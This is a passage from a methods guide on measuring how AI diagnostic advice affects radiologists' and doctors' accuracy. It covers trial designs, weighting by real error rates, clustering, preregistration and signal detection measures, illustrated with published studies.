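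Seeded errors could well have the same effect, although Becker and colleagues studied letters rather than advice. Radiologists who come across several missed tumours in a morning may start to search unmarked scans more carefully, especially for tumours of that kind. A hospital that seeds cases into live work might welcome this, but in a trial the extra care makes people look more vigilant than they normally are.

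The tester can reduce the problem by showing each person few errors and testing more people. The table uses the software from the start of the section and assumes that it also flags 5% of healthy scans.

| Kind of scan | In 100,000 ordinary scans | In a test session of 100 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour, flagged | 475 | 16 |
| Tumour, missed by the software | 25 | 4 |
| Healthy, flagged | 4,975 | 8 |
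| Healthy, not flagged | 94,525 | 72 |

If 40 radiologists each saw four missed tumours, they would make 160 decisions about them. If the four come from a pool of 40, every missed tumour gets four readings and no single scan dominates the results. Missed tumours are still 160 times as common in the session as in practice, so the hospital cannot simply report the trial's average accuracy.

### From the test's error rate to the real one

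The usual correction is to measure accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, then weight the two figures by how often each kind of advice occurs in practice. For example, radiologists might be right on 80% of scans unaided, 90% with right advice and 40% with wrong advice.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Calculation | Aided accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.70 × 90 + 0.30 × 40 | 75% |
| 20% | 0.80 × 90 + 0.20 × 40 | 80% |
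| 5% | 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 40 | 87.5% |

A trial with 30% wrong advice would find that the software costs five points of accuracy. The same radiologists, behaving in exactly the same way, would gain 7.5 points in a hospital where 5% of the advice is wrong. The break-even point is 20%, because right advice adds ten points and wrong advice takes away 40, so it takes four right suggestions to make up for one wrong one. In general:

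break-even error rate = gain from right advice / (gain from right advice + loss from wrong advice)

Weighting can also change comparisons between people. At the 30% error rate in Dratsch and colleagues' main set, the very experienced radiologists would average 71% correct and the inexperienced ones 62%. At a 5% error rate, the averages would be 80% and 77%. A hospital that looked only at the 5% figures might see little reason to train its juniors, although they would still follow wrong advice far more often than the very experienced radiologists.

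The calculation assumes that people respond to wrong advice in the same way however rare it is, which the experiments on monitoring make doubtful. Suppose that when only 5% of the advice is wrong, radiologists check less and their accuracy on those scans drops from 40% to 20%. Overall accuracy becomes 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 20 = 86.5%, just one point lower, so it is still fairly safe to conclude that the software helps on average. But radiologists would be wrong on 80% of the scans that the software gets wrong, instead of 60%, and a hospital that had set a limit on this loss could exceed it without noticing. Wickens (2021), in *The higher the tree, the harder it falls*, argues that the more automation helps when it is right, the more it hurts when it fails. If so, improving the model will also change the 40% accuracy on scans that the software gets wrong.

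The calculation also assumes that unaided accuracy is 80% on every kind of scan. Suppose instead that, in the trial with 30% wrong advice, unaided radiologists are right on 86% of the scans the software gets right and 66% of those it gets wrong. Their average is still 80%, but right advice now raises accuracy by only four points, while wrong advice lowers it by 26. The break-even error rate falls from 20% to about 13%. At an error rate of 5%, unaided accuracy would be 85%, so the software's benefit would be 2.5 points instead of 7.5.

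The copilot study suggests that such differences can be large. If we assume that a doctor and a copilot always named the same illness when both were right, the study's counts imply the following rates for the doctors' first diagnosis.

| | Copilot's suggestion was right | Copilot's suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion hidden | 47 of 73 right (64%) | 14 of 47 right (30%) |
| Suggestion shown | 73 of 89 right (82%) | 6 of 51 right (12%) |

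About half of the 70-point gap in the bottom row was there when the doctors could not see the copilot, so the advice does not explain all of it. These are unadjusted figures from 13 doctors, so the exact sizes are uncertain. A hospital can fill in the same four cells by running its software in the background while radiologists read unaided. It then has to weight both rows by the software's real error rate, because the unaided average depends on the mix of cases as much as the aided one does.

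## Comparing judgement with and without the model

To find out how its software affects its radiologists' judgement, a hospital has to compare the decisions they make using the software with judgements made without it. The unaided judgements can come from other radiologists, from the same radiologists on another day, or from the same radiologists a minute before they see the software's advice. The less a source costs the hospital, the harder it is to be sure that the judgements are really unaided.

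### Separate groups

The most direct design is to randomly assign some radiologists to work with the model and others without it. The difference in average accuracy between the groups estimates the effect of having the model. Nobody has to read the same scan twice. The second group can stay without the model for months, so the design is well suited to measuring slow effects such as loss of skill. It can also reveal reduced effort, because people who never had a partner show how hard someone works when nobody else is checking. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), one group inspected circuit boards alone while another inspected boards that a robot had already checked.

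The main drawback is the number of participants needed. If radiologists' accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, two random groups of ten will often differ in average accuracy by three or four points even when neither uses the software. The comparison is also weaker if people refuse to work without the model, as many of METR's developers did.

It is tempting to save participants by randomising scans instead, so that each radiologist sees advice on half of them. The Dane County bail trial worked this way, with one judge who saw the formula's recommendation only on even-numbered cases. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, object that this assumes advice on one case has no effect on decisions in others. A judge who gets advice only half the time may largely ignore it to stay consistent. In their simplest model:

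chance of following the advice = b + a × share of earlier cases with advice

Here b is the chance that a judge who has seen no advice before follows it when they would otherwise have decided differently, and a is how much that chance rises when the judge gets advice on every case. Suppose b is 0.3, a is 0.4, and the formula recommends cash bail in 20 more cases per hundred than the judge would choose alone. With advice on half the cases, the judge follows it in 50% of the cases where they disagree, and requires bail in 10 more of every hundred cases with advice. With advice on every case, the judge follows it in 70% of those disagreements and requires bail in 14 more. A trial that randomly chose half the cases for advice would therefore find an increase of 10 per hundred, but a court that used the formula in every case would have an increase of 14.

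The half-and-half trial can also overstate the effect. If a judge can act on only so many "high risk" warnings, each warning will have less effect when judges see them on every case. Raji and Liu also used the Dane County data to simulate judges who follow advice more readily the more often they see it. Dividing the cases among these judges differently changed the estimated effect by up to tenfold for non-white women, but hardly at all for white men. There is little direct evidence that real judges behave like the simulated ones. Still, Raji and Liu argue that the original researchers' test for such spillovers could not have settled the matter, because it examined the order of the cases while the overall share with advice stayed the same. If the hospital plans to run its software on every scan, it is safer to assign each radiologist to use it on all scans or none.

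### The same people twice

In a crossover, every participant works both with and without the model. Each participant is compared with themselves, so differences in skill largely cancel out. A washout period separates the two sessions and is long enough for participants to forget the cases. In *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, each radiologist interpreted half the cases with AI and half without, then swapped the halves after a month.

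Swapping the order for half the radiologists matters because people may improve with practice or get tired of the task. Suppose the model adds four points to accuracy and practice adds three in the second session. The model appears to add seven points if everyone reads unaided first, but only one if everyone reads with the model first. Averaging the two orders gives four points, the model's actual effect.

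Researchers often skip this step. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study with 90 chest X-rays and 12 seeded errors, the session without AI always came first. The researchers sensibly wanted to keep the AI's marks from influencing the unaided readings, but this order mixes the effect of practice with the effect of the AI. The average gap of 114 days between sessions makes radiologists less likely to remember particular X-rays, but it doesn't rule out their getting better at the task. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* put the aided session first for all three of its radiologists, with a gap of at least two weeks between sessions.

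Balancing the order still gives a wrong estimate if using the model changes how people work afterwards. In the example above, suppose that radiologists who start with the model become less careful and lose two points in their later unaided session. Their unaided accuracy then rises by one point instead of three, so the model appears to add three points in that order instead of one. The estimated benefit, averaged over the two orders, rises from four points to five because the model made the radiologists' unaided work worse.

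A longer washout helps only if the harm fades, and it will not fade if the radiologists use the software at work in the meantime. A crossover therefore suits effects that appear and disappear with the advice, such as anchoring, while separate groups are better for lasting effects.

Comparing more than two arrangements requires testing them in more orders. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, the protocol for a survey about AI in surgery, uses four orders for its four scenarios. The orders are chosen so that each scenario appears once in every position and once directly after each of the others. A hospital could use the same scheme to compare no software with three versions of the display.

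### Many readers, many cases

Tests of medical imaging usually combine these ideas in a multi-reader multi-case study, a reader study in which researchers compare several clinicians' readings of many images with a reference answer. According to *G4 & the balanced metric family*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often recommends this design. If the study's readers and cases are representative, its results estimate how the software changes typical readers' performance on typical cases.

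As *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* explains, the study can be fully crossed, with every reader interpreting every image, or split into blocks. With 20 radiologists and 400 scans, a fully crossed study requires 16,000 readings, since each radiologist reads each scan twice. If four groups of five radiologists each take a different 100 scans, the study requires 4,000 readings. It still covers all 400 scans, but only five radiologists read each one.

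The drawback is that almost all such studies take place outside the clinic, with old images and no patient waiting. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) accepts that a laboratory can hardly duplicate clinical conditions, but notes that a trial in a clinic may need too many patients when the disease is rare. It also lists software features that can affect the result, including the shape and number of the marks and whether they appear during or after the reading.

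The design should also depend on when radiologists see the software's marks. *Performance evaluation methods for improvements at post-market* reports that the FDA's guidance recommends a crossover with a four-week washout for software that radiologists consult from the start. For software that acts as a second reader, radiologists can read each image unaided and then look at the marks straight away. This is quick, but any improvement could come partly from having a second look. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists read every X-ray without the software and then again with it in the same sitting, and the analysis did not correct for the effect of the second look.

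### Why a first judgement is not an unaided one

In the cheapest design, each person answers a case, sees the model's advice and answers the same case again within minutes. The researcher can see exactly which answers changed, which makes this the natural design for studying when people accept or reject advice. For example, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses the predictions people make before seeing the advice as the human baseline.

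But people making a first judgement know that advice will follow, so they may make a rough guess and wait for help. They may also have begun to doubt themselves after the model's answers differed from theirs on earlier cases.

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice can also change how they use it. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) warns that people who have just stated their own decision may be less inclined to follow the AI, and that the procedure may not resemble real use. A 2026 experiment on matching faces, *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, found that delaying and selectively showing the advice reduced overreliance but also led people to disregard correct advice more often.

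More seriously, having people answer before they see the prediction can prevent the loss that the hospital wants to measure. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. People who have to answer first have already made that effort by the time they see the prediction.

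The following invented figures show how far the result could be off.

| How the radiologists work | Correct decisions per 100 scans |
|---|---|
| Without access to the model | 85 |
| First judgement, knowing that advice will follow | 82 |
| Final decision after the first judgement | 86 |
| Decision with the advice on screen from the start | 83 |

The real gain from this way of working is one point, but the hospital would see an improvement from 82 to 86 and conclude that the model adds four. If the hospital then installs the software so that its marks appear as soon as a scan opens, it will lose two points.

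How often people put in less effort because they expect advice afterwards is uncertain. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested a similar situation with pairs of people who searched images for rare targets, one after the other. When the second person could not see the first person's marks, neither put in less effort. People in pairs searched for longer than people working alone and found more targets, but raised more false alarms. When the marks were visible, the second inspectors searched for less time than the first, found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. The partner was a person rather than a model, but the results suggest that seeing someone else's answer reduces effort more than knowing that another check will follow.

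*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition* describes one remedy, in which participants judged all the cases without AI support before judging them again with it. That gives a cleaner baseline than alternating between the two on every case, although practice may still improve the second set of judgements. It is better to add a separate group that never sees the advice. If that group is as accurate as the other group was in its first judgements, the hospital can be fairly confident in treating those first judgements as unaided.

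### Heart sounds and a failing model

An otherwise careful experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, published in November 2026, is hard to interpret because it had no such group. It tested whether doctors notice when a model starts to fail, and whether it helps to make them answer first, a form of cognitive forcing.

Forty-eight participants each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They could replay each recording and saw two visual displays of it. The researchers told participants the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations by hand so that it was right on nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half gave a first judgement, saw the recommendation and could then change their answer.

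| Both groups together | First ten sounds | Last ten sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model | 90% | 0% |
| Accuracy of aided decisions | 81% | 58% |
| Confidence in the final answer, from 1 to 5 | 3.39 | 3.04 |
| Trust in the model, from 1 to 5 | 3.40 | 3.03 |

The accuracy of first judgements did not change significantly over the four blocks, but people's confidence in them fell. From the second block onwards, aided decisions were less accurate than first judgements. In the last block the model was always wrong, so anyone who changed an answer to match it replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

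The experiment gives no sign that answering first protected people. In the last block, people who answered first were right on 52% of sounds, compared with 65% for those who got the advice first. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted the opposite. The two groups' results diverged significantly over the four blocks, but the last block alone is weaker evidence, because the standard deviations in the paper imply a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to +27 points for the 12.5-point gap. The results don't establish that answering first does harm.

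Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) volunteered afterwards that the model had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed. The signs were plain, since someone who judged 75% of the sounds correctly without the model would have disagreed with it about three times in the first ten sounds and seven or eight times in the last ten. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants blamed themselves for the disagreements because they believed the model was 96% accurate. The falling confidence fits this explanation.

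The first judgements may not have been truly unaided, because by the thirtieth sound the model's advice had already contradicted people's judgements many times. Schlicker and colleagues treat the first judgements as an unassisted baseline because people heard and saw the same material before and after the advice, but that is true only of each sound taken alone. The repeated contradictions lowered people's confidence but do not seem to have reduced their accuracy.

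Because the order of the blocks was fixed, everyone met the worst model last, so tiredness or boredom could have contributed to the decline. Tiredness alone should also have made first judgements less accurate, but their accuracy did not fall significantly, so it probably does not explain most of the fall in aided accuracy. It could explain the loss of confidence. A third group judging the same 40 sounds without a model would have shown whether people lose confidence anyway. Varying the order of the blocks would also have helped, although a model that fails and then recovers is a different situation from one that steadily gets worse.

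In the last block, the researchers also deliberately paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign that the system had broken down. A participant who trusted the picture could therefore answer wrongly without being influenced by the recommendation. The mismatch did not significantly reduce the accuracy of first judgements, which people made with the same material, and confidence had already fallen by the third block. But a confusing picture may also have made people more willing to accept advice. Schlicker and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the mismatch from the effect of a model that was always wrong.

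The paper calls all 48 participants physicians, but 18 were medical students in their final year. Another 19 were resident doctors and only 11 were more experienced, so the results are more informative about a hospital's newest doctors than about its cardiologists. Taking experience into account did not change the conclusions, but with about five or six experienced doctors per group, the study could easily have missed a difference related to experience.

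### Advice before or after the doctor's own assessment

A second randomised trial from 2026, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared the same two orders with a much better model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American doctors up to six written cases to diagnose in an hour. The doctors worked with a version of GPT-4 that analysed the case, compared its analysis with theirs and commented on the differences. One group of 27 saw the model's analysis first. The other 43 wrote their own answers using ordinary resources such as Google, then consulted the model and revised their answers.

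| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors' first answers, before consulting the model | 75% |
| Final answers, doctor first | 82% |
| Final answers, model first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to +7.6). Doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, but this was a secondary result with a wide interval (1.1 to 16).

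Everett and colleagues describe the 75% as the score of doctors using conventional resources only. It comes from the first answers of the 43 doctors who knew that they would consult the model next, so it may understate what doctors can do alone. These first answers were probably not much worse than unaided ones, because doctors without the model had a median score of 74% in the earlier GPT-4 trial, which used the same cases and scoring. However, this comparison is between different doctors in different years. Some of the rise from 75% to 82% may also come from thinking again, because the 43 doctors had a second look at each case as well as a model to consult, and no group had a second look without the model.

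The trial also revealed a problem that does not arise with simpler models. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but did not always do so. In 29 sampled cases from this group, the model's "independent" list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time. In 29 sampled cases from the other group, where the chat did not contain a doctor's answers, the list included all three diagnoses that a doctor in the first group had given for the same case only 3% of the time. The groups therefore differed in what advice they received as well as when they received it. Testers who record first judgements should keep them out of the model's input, unless the real system will also receive them.

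The two experiments don't settle which order is better. The heart-sound model was wrong half the time overall, so a procedure that made people follow its advice more readily would do harm. The same procedure would help with the diagnostic model, which usually outscored the doctors. A hospital has to test the order it intends to use, with a model that makes mistakes about as often as the one it will use.

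### How many people and how many cases

Each group in the heart-sound experiment had 24 people who judged 40 sounds, or 960 judgements in all. They carry much less information than 960 judgements by 960 people, because a careful listener tends to be right again and again and a poor one wrong again and again. Statisticians call this clustering. If everyone judges the same number of cases:

equivalent independent judgements = total judgements / (1 + (cases per person − 1) × ρ)

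Here ρ is the within-person correlation, which measures how much more alike two judgements are when they come from the same person. When ρ is 0, every judgement counts in full, and when it is 1, all of a person's judgements together count as one. Even a correlation of 0.1 gives a divisor of 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9, so 960 judgements count as about 196 independent ones.

| People | Cases each | Total judgements | Equivalent independent judgements |
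|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 40 | 960 | 196 |
| 24 | 80 | 1,920 | 216 |
| 48 | 40 | 1,920 | 392 |
| 96 | 10 | 960 | 505 |

Doubling the number of people doubles the effective sample size, while doubling the number of cases each person judges adds only 20. With an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size for 24 people can't exceed 24 / 0.1 = 240, no matter how many cases they judge. If accuracy is 75%, an analysis that ignored clustering would report a margin of error of about three points, when the true margin is about six.

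Comparing separate groups takes many participants because radiologists differ in skill. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 75% to 70%, a trial would need the equivalent of about 1,250 independent judgements per group, or roughly 153 radiologists in each group reading 40 scans apiece. Few hospitals have that many. In a crossover, each radiologist works both with and without the model, so differences in skill cancel out. With 24 people in each of two separate groups, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy would be nearly nine percentage points. In a crossover with only 24 people in total, each judging 40 cases with the model and 40 without, it would be about four. The crossover figure assumes the model affects everyone equally. Yu and colleagues found that the effect varies between radiologists, so the real margin would be wider.

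More people cannot make up for too few cases. If one wrong mark happens to look very convincing, it will mislead the hundredth radiologist as readily as the first. In a fully crossed study, the uncertainty about the model's average effect has roughly three parts:

variance = variation between people / number of people + variation between cases / number of cases + remaining variation / (people × cases)

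Suppose that 20 radiologists read 30 scans on which the model is wrong. The model's effect has a standard deviation of 6 points between radiologists and 15 points between scans, and the remaining variation has a standard deviation of 50 points. The variance of the estimated average effect is 36/20 + 225/30 + 2,500/600 = 13.5, which gives a standard error of 3.7 points. Doubling the number of radiologists would reduce the standard error to 3.2, while doubling the number of scans would reduce it to 2.8. In this example, the hospital should search its archive for more scans that the model got wrong before it recruits more radiologists.

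The analysis therefore has to treat both the people and the cases as samples from larger populations. A mixed-effects model can do this by allowing each person and each case to differ from the average. Schlicker and colleagues allowed for differences between people but not between sounds, so strictly speaking their results apply only to other doctors listening to the same 40 sounds. This matters more when comparing blocks, which used different sounds, than when comparing groups, which heard the same ones. A pilot study to make the blocks equally difficult reduced the problem, but ten sounds per block is still a small sample.

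Everett and colleagues also allowed for differences between doctors but treated their six cases as fixed. They planned the trial's size by number of cases, aiming for 225, enough to detect a ten-point difference between the orders but not a three-point one. They randomised whole sessions of up to five doctors instead of individuals. That can leave the groups unbalanced, and 15 of the 27 doctors in the model-first group came from one hospital, compared with 15 of the 43 in the other group. If doctors in the same session resemble one another, the analysis should allow for that too.

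### Fixing the plan and the conditions in advance

A trial with two groups, four blocks and measures of accuracy, confidence and trust allows dozens of comparisons, and a few will look impressive by chance. Researchers guard against this by preregistering the study, which means publishing their main comparison, number of participants and exclusion rules before collecting data. Schlicker and colleagues preregistered their study, and when answering first failed to help, they reported that their prediction had been wrong. Without a registered plan, they could easily have presented the surprising result in the last block as what they had been looking for.

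The plan should also state which participants' answers will be analysed. In *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment*, a registered trial with people in leadership roles, Rønning (2026) commits to comparing how much the two groups revise their answers across all eligible participants, whatever they answered at first. A researcher who could decide later to analyse only people whose first answers were right, or only those whose first answers were wrong, would have several chances to find an effect. If the treatment had influenced the first answers, selecting people by those answers would also make the two groups no longer comparable.

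Researchers who haven't preregistered a study can at least be open about it. In *Borrowed or kept?*, a 2026 experiment, people reasoned with AI help and then without it. The paper lists which decisions the researchers had recorded in a dated internal plan before analysing the data. For each later decision, it reports whether a different choice would have changed the result. This is weaker than a public registration because readers have to trust the date on the plan.

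The plan should also specify conditions that seem incidental, because they can change how much people rely on the model. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, paying for accuracy made participants more likely to override the advice. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants who had reason to worry about how they looked to others followed the AI's recommendations 4.5 percentage points less often. They were replacing recommendations they knew to be 85% accurate with their own answers, which were right only about a quarter of the time. Their first choices were no different, so anyone comparing only first judgements would have missed the effect. A radiologist who knows that the head of department will read the trial's results may overrule the software out of the same concern. The hospital should decide beforehand who will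 see individual results, tell the participants, and keep the same arrangement once the software is in use.

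## Measuring whether people can still tell cases apart, and where they set the threshold

As the earlier example with 200 scans showed, a model can make radiologists more willing to flag scans while their overall accuracy stays the same. A test therefore needs one measure of how well people tell scans with tumours from healthy ones, and another of how much evidence they require before they flag one. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, provides both measures.

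### From hits and false alarms to d' and c

A radiologist who flags a scan with a tumour scores a *hit*, and one who clears it makes a *miss*. Flagging a healthy scan is a *false alarm*, and clearing it is a *correct rejection*. The hit rate, H, is the share of scans with tumours that the radiologist flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of healthy scans that they flag. (Medical papers often call the hit rate "sensitivity". In signal detection theory, sensitivity means the ability to tell the two kinds of scan apart.)

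The theory assumes that each scan gives the radiologist an impression of how suspicious it looks. Scans with tumours look more suspicious on average, but some harmless shadows look worse than some tumours, so the impressions form two overlapping bell curves. The radiologist sets a threshold, or criterion, and flags every scan that looks more suspicious than that. If both curves are normal distributions with the same spread, then:

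d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Most spreadsheets can calculate it. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. It is 0 for someone who is guessing and close to 5 for someone who is almost never wrong. The criterion, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the peaks. The radiologist requires more evidence to flag a scan when c is positive, and less when it is negative.

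| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 33% |
| d' | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 | 1.28 + 0.44 = 1.72 |
| c | 0 | −0.42 |
| Accuracy if half the scans contain tumours | 80% | 78.5% |
| Tumours found in 1,000 scans, 50 with tumours | 40 | 45 |
| False alarms in the same 1,000 scans | 190 | about 314 |

These radiologists can tell scans with tumours from scans without them about as well as before, but they now flag scans on weaker evidence. When 5% of scans contain a tumour, this change produces about 25 false alarms for each additional tumour found.

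The best threshold depends on the harm that each error does and on p, the share of scans with tumours:

best c = ln[(1 − p) / p × harm of a false alarm / harm of a miss] / d'

When 5% of scans are positive, the best c is 0 if a missed tumour does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm, and −0.42 if it does about 39 times as much. A hospital that agrees on this ratio of harms before the trial can work out whether the model moved its radiologists towards the best threshold or away from it.

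If a radiologist finds every tumour, H is 100% and d' is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to each of the four counts, so 10 hits out of 10 become 10.5 out of 11, or 95%, while 50 out of 50 become 99%. Because the corrected value depends on the number of cases, that number should be the same with and without the model.

One person's d' is also imprecise. A radiologist with 80% hits and 20% false alarms on 50 scans of each kind has a d' of 1.68, with a margin of error of about 0.56. *Interacting with fallible AI*, a 2025 study of people's responses to wrong AI advice, estimated everyone's d' and c in a single statistical model. Its estimates show the extra uncertainty in conditions with fewer cases, which are usually the ones where the advice is wrong.

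Averaging each radiologist's d' is better than calculating a single d' from everyone's pooled decisions. Suppose one radiologist has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 40%, and another has rates of 60% and 5%. Each has a d' of 1.90, but their pooled rates, 77.5% and 22.5%, give a d' of 1.51. If a model led the two to use the same threshold, the pooled d' would rise even though neither had become better at reading scans.

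### Recommendations that lower the threshold

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) found a change in threshold that did not show up in accuracy. In the experiment, 290 lay people judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Each person judged ten sets with feedback and then ten without. Some groups received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation, and a control group had no AI.

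| Kind of help | Difference in c from people without AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools to explore alternatives | −0.21 |
| Tools to explore the evidence, no recommendation | −0.09 (could be chance) |

Neither accuracy nor d' differed detectably between the groups. All three groups with recommendations accepted a theme on weaker evidence than the control group, and the shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation. People who received only a recommendation were the fastest, at 29 seconds per decision, compared with 49 seconds for those who explored the evidence without a recommendation.

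The shift, which Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias", may not have harmed these participants. The control group's c was about 1.16, so they were very reluctant to say that a theme was present, and c stayed well above zero even in the groups with recommendations. If d' had been 1, lowering c from 1.16 to 0.82 would have raised hits from 25% to 37% and false alarms from 5% to 9%. With the theme present in half the sets, accuracy would have risen by almost four points. The experiment is good evidence that recommendations move people's thresholds, but whether a lower threshold is worse depends on where the best threshold is.

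Participants who knew more about the task had a higher d', but their knowledge did not predict their threshold, c, and Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible as novices to the influence of recommendations. That conclusion is too strong. It requires comparing how far recommendations moved the thresholds of more and less knowledgeable people, because those shifts could differ even if knowledge were unrelated to c overall. All the participants were also lay people recruited online, and being good at word puzzles is very different from having years of experience reading scans.

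Trained radiologists show a similar pattern. *Software using artificial intelligence for nodule and cancer detection*, a systematic review of lung screening, covers seven studies in which radiologists could see AI marks while they read. In all seven, the radiologists found more of what they were looking for and also raised more false alarms, though the effect on false alarms was unclear when they were looking for nodules of any size.

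Knowing that hits and false alarms both rose isn't enough to tell whether the radiologists' ability improved. For cancerous nodules, hits rose by 15 points and false alarms by six. If the radiologists started at 80% hits and 10% false alarms, those changes would raise d' from 2.1 to 2.6. In studies of lung cancer detection, hits rose by as little as three points and false alarms by as much as eight. Combined, those changes would lower d' to 1.9 from the same starting point.

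The software's threshold can also affect radiologists' decisions. In *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities*, six radiologists read chest X-rays from 375 patients with the same software in two settings, one that flagged more and one that flagged less. They raised fewer false alarms for lung opacities with the setting that flagged less, and their hit rate did not differ significantly. A hospital that changes this setting after a trial is therefore no longer using the system it tested.

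### The best a person and a model could do together

Knowing d' for the person and the model makes it possible to calculate how well they could do together if the person used the advice perfectly. Suppose that the model shows how strong its evidence is, for example as a score, and that its errors are unrelated to the person's. The best possible result is then:

best d' = √(d' of person² + d' of model²)

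To reach the d' given by the formula, the person weights each source of evidence by its own d' and adds the two. The average total is then higher for scans with tumours than for scans without, and the difference is the sum of the two squared d' values. The standard deviation of the total is the square root of that sum. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives the formula.

Many systems only flag a case or leave it unflagged, which discards the difference between a near-certain tumour and a borderline one. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated how much a perfect user could gain from such yes-or-no advice. They found a close approximation:

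best d' with yes-or-no advice ≈ √(d' of person² + d' of model² − 0.3 × d' of person × d' of model)

In the table, the person always has a d' of 1, which means 69.1% accuracy when half the cases are positive. The d' values in the third column come from Meyer and Kuchar's full calculation.

| d' of the model | Best d' with graded evidence | Best d' with yes-or-no advice | Accuracy of the better one alone | Best accuracy with yes-or-no advice |
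|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| 1 | 1.41 | 1.30 | 69.1% | 74.2% |
| 2 | 2.24 | 2.06 | 84.1% | 84.8% |

Even someone who uses the model perfectly will do meaningfully better than the stronger of the two alone only when person and model are about equally good. When the model is much stronger, the person can add less than one percentage point, and a slight tendency to overrule the model will wipe that out. This is one reason complementarity is so rare. When the model is much weaker, the danger is that the person trusts it too much.

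All of these figures assume unrelated errors. If the errors of two equally good detectors have a correlation of ρ, their best combined d' from graded evidence is √(2 / (1 + ρ)) times the d' of either one. For two detectors with a d' of 1, the combined d' falls from 1.41 to 1.15 when the correlation is 0.5, and to 1 when they always make the same errors. Since the same scans are often hard for both radiologists and software, the real ceiling is probably well below the one in the table.

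People may also fail to notice the overlap and count the same evidence twice. Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, and a positive blood test multiplies the odds by nine. After a positive test, the doctor should put the chance of disease at 50%. If a model that uses the same blood test then flags the patient, and the doctor treats the flag as independent evidence of equal strength, the doctor's estimate rises to 90% even though the flag added no new evidence.

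*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* calls this mistake correlation neglect. In its theoretical model, advice that contains real information can still make decisions worse, because double counting the information that the person and the AI share can do more harm than the new information does good. When a moderate amount of their information overlaps, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, while a stronger one improves them.

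### How far people fall short

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, compared how people combine advice with their own judgement against seven statistical models. In three experiments, 113 adults judged whether images of tiny dots were mostly orange or mostly blue, with and without an automated aid. The aid was right 93% of the time (a d' of 3). Participants knew this and received feedback after every image.

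The aid raised participants' d' by 0.54 on average. Each of the seven models is a rule for combining the person's judgement with the aid's. The table compares the d' each rule would have produced with the d' participants achieved.

| Rule for combining the judgements | d' under the rule minus people's d' |
|---|---|
| Weight the aid's graded evidence and one's own by their d' | +1.00 |
| Give both equal weight | +0.92 |
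| Move one's own threshold by the ideal amount after each yes or no | +0.69 |
| Answer yes if either the person or the aid favours yes | +0.46 |
| Leave every decision to whichever is better overall | +0.29 |
| When they disagree, take the aid's answer 93% of the time | +0.11 |
| When they disagree, toss a coin | −0.27 |

People using the aid did better than if they had tossed a coin, but worse than if they had copied the aid's answers. The average hit and false-alarm rates imply that they were right on about 84% of images without the aid and 90% with it, while the aid alone was right on 93%. Using its yes-or-no answers ideally would have raised their accuracy to about 95%.

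In two of the experiments, the aid also showed a number for the strength of its evidence, but people did no better with the number than without it. Awarding points for right answers made no clear difference either. The researchers had told participants only that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right, so a calibrated percentage might be more useful.

People moved their thresholds in the right direction after each piece of advice, but only about half as far as they should have. In the combined analysis, the threshold measure c was about −0.54 after a "yes" from the aid and +0.60 after a "no", against ideal values of −1.19 and +1.19. Another explanation fitted the data equally well, in which each person defers to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, however sure they feel. Bartlett and McCarley prefer to explain the results by threshold shifts, because the alternative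 would require people to differ enormously in how often they defer.

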